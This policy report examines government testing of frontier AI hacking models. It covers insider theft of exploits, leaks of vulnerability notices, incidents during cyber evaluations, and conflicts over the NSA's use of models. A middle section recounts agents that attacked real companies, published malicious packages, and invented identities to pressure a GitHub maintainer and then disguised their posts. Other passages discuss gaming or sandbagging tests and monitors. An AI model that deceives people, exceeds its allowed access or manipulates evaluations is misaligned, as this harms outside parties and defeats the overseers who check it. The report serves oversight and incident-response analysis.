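Peter Williams stole for money, whereas Schulte, according to prosecutors, wanted revenge on his employer. Williams was an executive and later general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and selected allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he admitted in his plea that he stole eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker.

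Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access to it. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he copied the code to a portable drive, then used his own computer to remove identifying details from it before sending it on. Isolating a model in a government laboratory in the same way would protect it against foreign hackers, but much less against the staff.

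Williams made his first deal in April 2022, for about $240,000. Trenchant did not learn of a leak until October 2024, when the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant put Williams in charge of the inquiry, then dismissed one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything. Williams kept selling, and signed another contract in June 2025, just before a meeting with the FBI about the thefts. He confessed that August, only after agents had shown him their evidence.

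Williams could also see all the activity logs on the secure network, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Logs are poor protection against theft by the person who reads them, so someone outside the team should read them, preferably someone who doesn't report to its manager.

His career should worry anyone who relies on background checks. In 2008 and 2009 he was a government tester himself, working for Australia's signals intelligence agency in a team that examined products for hidden flaws before they went onto classified networks. Nothing suggests that he stole anything then. He was evidently trustworthy enough for secret work for many years, and a check at the start of his career could hardly have predicted what he did in 2022.

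In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors said the tools would have let Russia reach millions of devices. His lawyer replied that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had chosen those he thought least harmful, and that nobody had shown he knew or intended that they would go to the Russian government. The department puts the company's loss at $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate of the value of two of the items.

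According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury said the broker, Operation Zero, had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. 404 Media's *Government Hacking Tools Are Now in Criminals' Hands (with Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai)* suggested that they had apparently also reached the Russian government and possibly Chinese criminals. If so, the tools had passed through several hands outside their owner's control. Williams had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians.

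### Microsoft's early warnings

Governments that send AI findings to trusted partners are copying an idea Microsoft has used since 2008. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies the details of flaws before the public hears of them, so their products can block attacks. Until 2025, the details sometimes included proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit SharePoint on 7 July and attributed them to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*.

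The attackers compromised more than 400 systems, according to the security company Eye Security. Cyber Security News reported that they also reached the US Department of Energy, including the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and that the department said the effect was minimal.

Dustin Childs, of the security company Trend Micro, thought that a partner had probably used the confidential notices to build the attack. The first notice went out 13 days before the attacks, which fits his view but doesn't prove it. Others had known of the flaws since May, including the people who ran the contest, and a skilled group could have found them independently. Microsoft opened an inquiry, but the 2025 leak is still only suspected. An earlier leak is better established. In 2012 Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for leaking data from the programme, according to Outlook Business'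 *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

Partners in China also have a duty that conflicts with secrecy, because Chinese rules since 2021 have required companies to report software flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. A partner there could therefore pass on a flaw without any employee breaking Chinese law. One partner, Qi An Xin, was also the second largest shareholder in i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company (The Wire China, 2025).

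In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to companies in countries with such rules, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Windows Central reported that the dozen or so Chinese members now get a general written description when the patch comes out. They and the customers they protect lose most of their head start. That loss seems acceptable, because a written description is much less useful to an attacker than working code, and the vulnerability is no longer secret by the time the description arrives.

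### How long the losses went unnoticed

| Case | What the owner held | Who let it out | How long before the owner noticed | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers | NSA hacking tools | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | WannaCry, on over 200,000 computers |
| Vault 7 | CIA hacking tools and documents | An employee | More than 10 months | Hundreds of millions of dollars; some operations closed |
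| Trenchant | Exploits for the US and its allies | A senior manager | 30 months from the first deal | An estimated $35 million |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Details of SharePoint flaws | Nobody proven; a partner suspected | Attacks began on the day of the last notice | Over 400 systems compromised |

The CIA and Trenchant each learned from an outsider what they had lost. If a government laboratory were equally slow, it would discover the theft of a model long after a 30-day review had ended. If the theft went undetected for ten months, as the CIA's did, the thief could use the model throughout its four-to-seven-month lead over freely downloadable ones before anyone warned the defenders.

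These cases can't show how often governments leak such tools, because nobody knows how many people have handled them without losing them, and the known thefts are again a biased sample. They also don't show that officials are less careful than companies, since Williams worked for a company and Microsoft's partners are private firms.

The precedents also apply less to analysts who test a model remotely on the developer's servers, because the CIA's developers, unlike these analysts, needed the files on their own network.

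### Exploits, logins and weights

The contracts Williams signed show that an exploit's value depends partly on whether it keeps working. The Russian buyer paid some of the money up front and promised more if the code continued to work. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which the buyer needed because a patch can make an exploit useless.

A patch rarely ends the danger from a leaked exploit at once. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that passed during 2025 from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals operating from China. Google said it was unclear how the kit spread. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that the kit may have begun as an American product.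 The exploits did not work on the latest version of iOS, but the criminals could still attack people who had not updated their phones. Google also warned that several groups had learned techniques from the kit and could reuse them with new flaws.

Copied weights are worse because the thief can produce more exploits. Suppose that a stolen model produces λ working exploits a day and that each one remains useful for W days on average. Once production has settled into a steady pace, the number of usable exploits at any time is

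N = λ × W.

If a stolen model produces one exploit a week and each lasts 180 days, Little's law from queueing theory implies that the thief has about 26 at any time. Patching one leaves 25, and the model replaces it within a week. A thief who had stolen only a single exploit would have none left once every target had installed the patch.

A stolen login falls between the two. If the developer cancels it after 14 days, a thief working at the same pace has two exploits but can't make more. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview had access for about 14 days.

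The pace of one a week is only an illustration. It would fall as the model ran out of flaws it could find, and the thief would need expensive computers to run the model. Defenders can also reduce W by running the same model, finding the same flaws and getting them patched. If each exploit then lasted only 30 days, the thief would have about four at a time instead of 26. After a theft of weights, giving defenders wider access to the model may therefore do more good than restricting it further.

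Each kind of stolen material loses its value in a different way:

| Stolen item | What ends or reduces its value | Who can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit, or list of unpatched flaws | A patch that people install | The software's maker and its users |
| Login to a hosted model | Cancellation | The developer, within minutes |
| Copied weights | Equally good models that anyone can download | Nobody who wants to undo the theft |
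| Weakness in a model's safeguards | A repair to the safeguards | The developer, if it can find one |
| Test questions and practice networks | New tests | The testing agency, over months |

### What findings and tests are worth to an adversary

For some thieves, a list of the flaws that Mythos found in classified American systems would be more useful than the model itself. A foreign intelligence service that stole Mythos would still have to get inside those systems before it could search them, while the list would tell it what to look for and which equipment to target. The list can also be read on an ordinary computer and is small enough to email, so controls designed to detect terabyte-sized transfers would miss it.

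People with much less skill can use findings about safeguards. Someone who learns how testers got past a model's refusals can try the same method on the public version. The method works only until the developer fixes the weakness, which is a reason for testers to tell the developer quickly and keep few copies of the findings.

A developer can use stolen tests in a different way, by training a model on the questions. Suppose a model solves 20% of exercises it has never seen, and its developer trains it to solve 20 of the 70 exercises in a test. It will solve those 20 and about 10 of the other 50, scoring about 43%. Testers can catch this by adding exercises that nobody outside the team has seen and comparing the model's scores on the old and new exercises. The same comparison would expose a model trained to fail the test, because it would do worse on the old exercises than on the new ones.

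Even a foreign laboratory that never submits its models for review could use the tests to make its models better at hacking. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. This requires tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as attacking a simulated company network that has a scoring program. A laboratory that stole Zero Energy would save most of UK AISI's five months of work and could train on the range as often as it liked. The testers would have to build another range before they could trust a score from a model that might have trained on the stolen one, and they would know to do so only if they had noticed the theft.

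## When a test reaches real computers

A test can also do damage without any theft or ill intent. The model in a cyber test usually has reduced safeguards, attack tools and an instruction to break into a target. The network settings that decide which outside addresses the test machines can reach should keep its attacks inside the exercise. If those settings are too loose and the model can't get into the practice target, it may try to break into other computers it can reach, some of which may belong to strangers.

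In 2026 several companies and UK AISI disclosed accidents of this kind. AISI's case is the best documented and the closest to the government vetting that the American order provides for.

### UK AISI's tests in July

In late July, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Analysts ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, on virtual machines that separated the agents from the institute's other systems. They gave the agents open internet access for downloading tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these choices as common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

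Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos agent took most of the 19 in a single sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

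The agent also sent files to real people in an attempt to get them or their AI coding assistants to run them. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. An agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no monitor built to watch these tests as they ran.

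AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. A tired volunteer, for example, could have approved the code. The institute notified GitHub and the other affected parties, and planned an outside review by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, there would be about a 2% chance of a split at least this uneven (Fisher's exact test). But the runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what an earlier one had left online, so the evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to this is weaker than the 2% suggests.

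### Company tests that were online by mistake

UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic thought its own were offline. Anthropic's staff began reviewing transcripts of cyber evaluations on 23 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic says it stopped all cyber evaluations the day the review began, found three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations and its evaluation partner, Irregular, on 27 July.

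The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. What they did next varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. A security company's scanner installed it automatically, and the code stole credentials and reached further systems.
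- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of its run, it recognised that it had reached an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

These versions lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training. Anthropic also uses versions with fewer safeguards. If a government asks for a version without refusal training too, it can't count on even that much restraint.

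Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, so a single supplier's mistake had affected at least three models over several months.

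Much less is public about Meta and Google. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) links to news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI breached an outside firm in a security test with an error in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, Google took about four months to confirm a breach that happened in May.

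Nobody knows how many such cases there have been. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by four companies between July and October, and estimated the real number at over 80. Johnson reported that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes could have happened over the summer. Both estimates are guesses, and an executive who sells security has a reason to guess high, but the January break-in shows that a company can overlook a case for months.

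### Anthropic's October review

On 9 October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some came from its researchers' everyday use of the models, and most were unrelated to tests of hacking ability. The company considered them much less severe than the break-ins.

When a university's online analysis tool returned an error during one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Mythos 5 twice accessed public data that agencies provide only for a fee. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after it lost its practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic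 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions were to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. They forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police website marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October.

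Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It is also removing training exercises that reward a model for getting around restrictions on its tools. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in staff tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. This is a weak test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

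### Faulty set-up or faulty behaviour

Some of these failures were mistakes by the testers. Irregular's machines were online when they should not have been, and the Philadelphia instructions had a gap. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also gave some agents a faulty prompt, which led them to conclude that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. It never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

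Other failures came from the models' behavior. Some of UK AISI's agents went outside the test's limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. At Anthropic, the research model stopped during part of its run, so being connected by mistake did not make an attack inevitable. In the university case, the model had an ordinary task and had not been falsely told it was in a simulation, but it exploited a stranger's server.

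A model's behaviour is harder to judge when the model may not know what is real. According to UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that edits its posts to look innocent may be knowingly deceiving a person, or it may think it is playing a game. Honest and accurate instructions would probably help a good deal if it thought it was playing a game, but much less if it knew the people were real.

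The published accounts disagree about what was to blame and whether the models "escaped". Johnson writes that the companies' models escaped from their test environments. AISI rejects the word for its own case because the agents used a connection it had given them and did not try to break out of the sandbox. The Next Web likewise attributes Anthropic's incidents to the misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out. In the Mitiga executive's interpretation, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, including a misunderstanding with its partner. But SecurityWeek reports that the company was most concerned about Mythos 5's reckless behaviour.

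These positions can be reconciled. A correct network setting would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that stopped as soon as it had reason to think its target was real. But a government tester controls only the setting, and it often tests a model because nobody yet knows how the model behaves. It should therefore plan for bad behaviour and take responsibility for the network boundary.

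### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such accidents. CISA said the practices were particularly meant for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. That description fits models in government tests as well as those in company laboratories. The table pairs each practice with a failure from 2026 that it would address.

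| Practice | What it involves | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Allow only listed sites; restrict contact between agents; state the limits of the task | Open internet at UK AISI; agents reusing another's accounts; Anthropic's tests online by mistake |
| 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before a run | UK AISI's outdated judgement about internet access; the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner |
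| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an agent out of bounds | UK AISI's lack of live monitoring |
| 4. Checking the monitors | Attack the monitors in tests; keep agents away from the logs | Anthropic's AI-run search, which missed the fourth break-in |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs; have people verify key facts; investigate similar agents | Doubt about whether agents knew their targets were real |
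| 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent automatically; pause similar agents | Four separate runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company |
| 7. Recovery | Before restarting, show that the new controls would have caught the incident | Restarting with the same faulty connection |
| 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through | Nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its call to the police |
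| 9. Government | Meet legal duties; volunteer incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA | Estimates of the number of cases that range from 30 to over 80 |
| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Google's four months to confirm a breach |

The technical controls would have helped most. If UK AISI's agents could have reached only a short list of download sites, a misleading prompt would at worst have spoiled a run. The institute already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time. In security rules published in August, Anthropic tells its partners to block internet access by default and allow connections only to the model.

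Telling an agent the limits of its task helps only if the testers describe the environment correctly. Anthropic's models were given a clear but false description, which probably made matters worse, because a model told it is offline has less reason to avoid attacking a company it finds. The agencies sensibly treat instructions as an addition to network controls, and they want testers to design those controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes.

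Monitoring is the hardest part to do well. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read, Johnson reported. The agencies want people to verify the key facts after an incident, and models from a different family to cross-check them. They also want testers to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor, according to the National Law Review. Automatic shutdown is also necessary. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that participants at a NIST workshop warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond.

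The Mitiga executive objects that the agencies wrote the practices for laboratories and not for the laboratories' victims, who weren't training or testing anything. This is partly unfair, because the eighth practice is about victims. But a hospital or software project can't follow practices meant for the organisation that attacked it, and depends on that organisation to notify it promptly. The executive says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would not help victims of a government's own tests.

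Following the practices can also make a leak more damaging. Testers should preserve the model's weights and full logs as far as needed to investigate an accident, although deleting both would best protect against theft. A government laboratory that holds a copy of the weights would then have to keep it after the test ends. Testers who use the model on the developer's servers can leave the weights there and need to protect only their own records.

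Accidents in classified tests may also stay secret. UK AISI published its failure within a week of finding it, which let other testers check their own connections. CAISSI drew on its own experience of secure testing to develop the practices, according to ExecutiveGov, but they don't require CAISSI or the NSA to disclose their own accidents. If an agent in a classified test attacked a small company, the company might never learn who was responsible.

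## When the testing agency can also use the model

An agency that tests models in secret could also use one in its own operations, and outsiders might never know. The NSA would have good reason to do this, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American government ones. It could use a newly found flaw to break into a network, or it could help get the flaw repaired. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409, and therefore which ones his own agency may receive for testing.

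An agency that both tests a model and can use it has a conflict of interest, even if everyone there obeys the law. A lower threshold for review would bring the NSA more models, and a flaw found in testing may be more useful to its hackers if it is left unrepaired. No public evidence suggests that Rudd has set the threshold with this in mind, and a developer can still decline the review.

### "All the models"

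In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference panel, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta, who reported the remark, pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, installing a version on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses or whether any developer has given it an unreleased one.

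His wish matches a separate national security directive from June, which told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, had argued that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American developer because nobody knows which company will lead next. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre.

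These are good arguments for letting the NSA buy models, but weaker ones for letting it use models it received for testing. A purchase contract can state which operations the developer accepts, while a developer that lends a model for a test may not have agreed to any.

### Reports of Mythos at the NSA

Almost everything known about operational use comes from unnamed sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources saying the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relayed the story, reporting that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations and that the model could help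 it break into networks in China or Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the same story, treats any role in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

The New York Times gave a more cautious account in August, as DiMolfetta relates. Current and former officials described the work as experimental. The NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The accounts agree that the agency has the model, but it remains unclear whether the agency has used it to break into foreign networks. Testing the model on these networks may differ little in practice from starting an intrusion, since finding a weakness is the first step of breaking in.

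Besides hacking, the NSA wants AI to help its analysts search the huge amounts of data it holds, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. A joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command is working out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the expertise and a Cyber Command officer leads the work, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

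None of these reports concerns a model that the NSA received for the 30-day review. The agency had Mythos Preview in April, before Trump signed the order. The nearest public example of a testing body giving spies access comes from Britain. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios report that Britain's intelligence services could use Mythos through UK AISI. If that is right, putting the testers in a science ministry does not by itself keep a model away from intelligence officers. The terms of that access are not public, so Anthropic may well have agreed to it.

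### Lawful use, broken terms and personal misuse

An agency's operational use of a model is lawful if the agency has legal authority for it, and within the developer's terms if the developer has agreed to it. The reported work with Mythos appears to meet both conditions, since Anthropic sent its own engineers and the supply to the NSA was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a planned contract for Anthropic's technology would keep the model away from Americans' data and omit the phrase "any lawful use", which the Defense Department had demanded. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

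Lawful use of a model can still be unwise. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The American order does little about such uses, because its detailed limits are in the unpublished framework.

An agency that received a model for testing and used it to break into a foreign ministry, for example, would go beyond the agreed purpose. No such case is public. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* contrasts the NSA's apparent use of Mythos for attack with Anthropic's offer of the model to selected institutions for defence. Anthropic could have agreed different terms with the NSA, so the contrast is not evidence of a breach, but it is better evidence that the company applies its own caution unevenly.

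The events of June suggest that different NSA teams had different permissions. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts lost access to Mythos 5 after the administration imposed export controls, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had lost the model because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The loss inconvenienced the red teams, but a limit on purpose should work this way, by tying permission to a particular job.

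Such a limit is hard to enforce. A developer can see how testers use a model on its own servers, but the NSA probably wouldn't enter a Chinese target's address where the company could log it. For operations, it would want the model on a government network, where the developer sees much less. Chips are also scarce, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the shortage is especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud. Testers and hackers may therefore have to share machines, with only accounts and logs to keep their work separate.

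The agency would also keep any exploits the model wrote during testing, so a ban on operational use has to cover those exploits as well as the model.

An analyst might also misuse a model for personal reasons, such as breaking into a former partner's email, without the agency or the developer knowing. There is no public case of a government analyst doing this, though an agency might not announce one. Kosiba said that a person would always "double-, triple-check" the NSA's use of models for compliance with the law. That may catch mistakes in official work, but it offers little protection if the person checking is the one misusing the model.

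### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The flaws a model finds add to the conflict, because the government can either report them to the software maker or keep them for its own use. It makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the public charter, favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to Inside Privacy, the White House released the charter after critics alleged that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld.

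An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it for review, and a board drawn from several agencies decides whether to disclose or withhold it. The board considers, among other things, how useful the flaw would be for gathering intelligence or acting against hostile hackers. According to Dark Reading, it can also compromise by publishing a way to reduce the danger without describing the flaw, or by restricting which agencies may use the flaw and how. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has withheld.

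Inside Privacy says the NSA runs the secretariat for the process, but *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a law firm's summary, says the National Security Council does. If Inside Privacy is right, the NSA manages a process in which it often has a stake, though it does not make the final decision alone.

The charter applies to new flaws however the government learns of them, so its wording seems to cover a zero-day that NSA analysts find with a model under review. But no public document confirms this. The charter is older than these models, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention the process.

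Flaws that foreign partners disclose to the United States, or that agencies use in sensitive operations, can also fall outside the normal review, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017). The review might therefore not cover a flaw that UK AISI found and passed to the NSA. It is also unclear whether a nondisclosure agreement with an AI developer could exempt a flaw, or whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under the charter. Congress may be able to find out, because the statute on Congress.wiki requires a yearly report that includes the flaws left out of the review.

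Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, reported in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were reconsidered from earlier years, so the government had apparently withheld those at first. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched, and the law does not require it to publish the number of flaws still withheld. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the secrecy was likely to matter more under Trump, whose administration had promised more offensive hacking.

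### Why AI strains the process

Between May and November 2026, Anthropic alone disclosed about 21 flaws a day in open-source software. At that rate, it would pass the government's total for 2023 in under two days. Many of those flaws would not interest a spy, but a board that weighs cases one at a time would struggle to sort them. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as models find exploitable flaws faster and in greater numbers than before.

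AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Suppose that somebody else has a fixed chance *r* of finding a withheld flaw each month. The chance that somebody has found it after *t* months is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

If *r* is 1%, the chance after a year is about 11%. If better models raise *r* to 10%, the chance is about 72%, so somebody else has probably found the flaw by the time the board reconsiders it. Both values are illustrative, but better models will almost certainly raise *r*. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, to find new flaws.

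A flaw that a model finds during a government review may stay secret for an even shorter time, because the developer's partners will soon have the same model. The NSA would then have a strong reason to use the flaw quickly and little reason to keep it for years. The board should probably reconsider such flaws before the partners get access, instead of waiting for its yearly review.

### The clearinghouse

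Executive Order 14409's clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, is meant to get flaws repaired. Under the Federal Register text, its job also includes coordinating searches for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work.

| | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it | Find and confirm flaws, then get them patched |
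| Who is in charge | A board drawn from several agencies | The Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director |
| Source of the flaws | Those the government learns of, with exceptions | Its own searches and voluntary work with AI companies and infrastructure operators |
| Can it keep a flaw for espionage? | Yes | The order gives it no such task |

The order doesn't require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds while testing a model. Such a flaw could go to the clearinghouse, to the VEP or, if an exception applies, to neither.

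The NSA could also exploit flaws that companies report to the clearinghouse for repair. It helped to form the clearinghouse, so it may see these reports, and the order does not forbid it to exploit the flaws before a patch is ready. The VEP excludes flaws that security researchers report to emergency response teams for immediate action, which suggests that officials accept that some reports should go straight to repair. A published rule extending this exclusion to the clearinghouse would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and without one, companies may hesitate to contribute.

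### The case for keeping flaws secret

Some flaws are worth keeping secret. Reporting a flaw in equipment that only a hostile army uses protects only that army. Reporting a flaw to a company in China may also reveal it to the Chinese government, because of the disclosure rules there. Once a target learns how spies got in, it can look for earlier break-ins and close similar routes. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, described withholding flaws as a temporary restriction for national security or law enforcement.

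These reasons apply best to equipment that Americans don't use. For common software, an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own country exposed too, and it may lose control of the exploit, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The reasons justify secrecy about particular flaws and methods, but not about how many flaws the government withholds or whether it may use a test model for espionage.

### The civilian testing centre

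A testing body that does no spying avoids much of this conflict because it has no operations in which to use an exploit. In the United States that body is CAISSI, but it is poorly placed to balance the NSA. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and a replacement resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The head of NIST now also runs the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year. The centre no longer publishes its reports, so nobody outside government can compare its judgement of a model with the NSA's.

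Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but an informal arrangement would leave few records if it did. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

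The intelligence agencies also have strong influence with the president. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Toh told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The force's task is somewhat broader than that, because its report, due to Trump within 120 days, must also cover civil liberties. None of the sources says that the testing centre answers to Clayton.

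Others reply that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible. The president's support would make it easier for the centre to get models from developers and computing time from other departments, and it badly needs both. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has also asked for it to get more money and support. But support that depends on one president can disappear quickly. Congress could instead give the centre a larger budget, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish its results with the classified passages removed. That would give it money and authority without making it answer informally to the White House.

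## When a vetted model's safeguards fail after release

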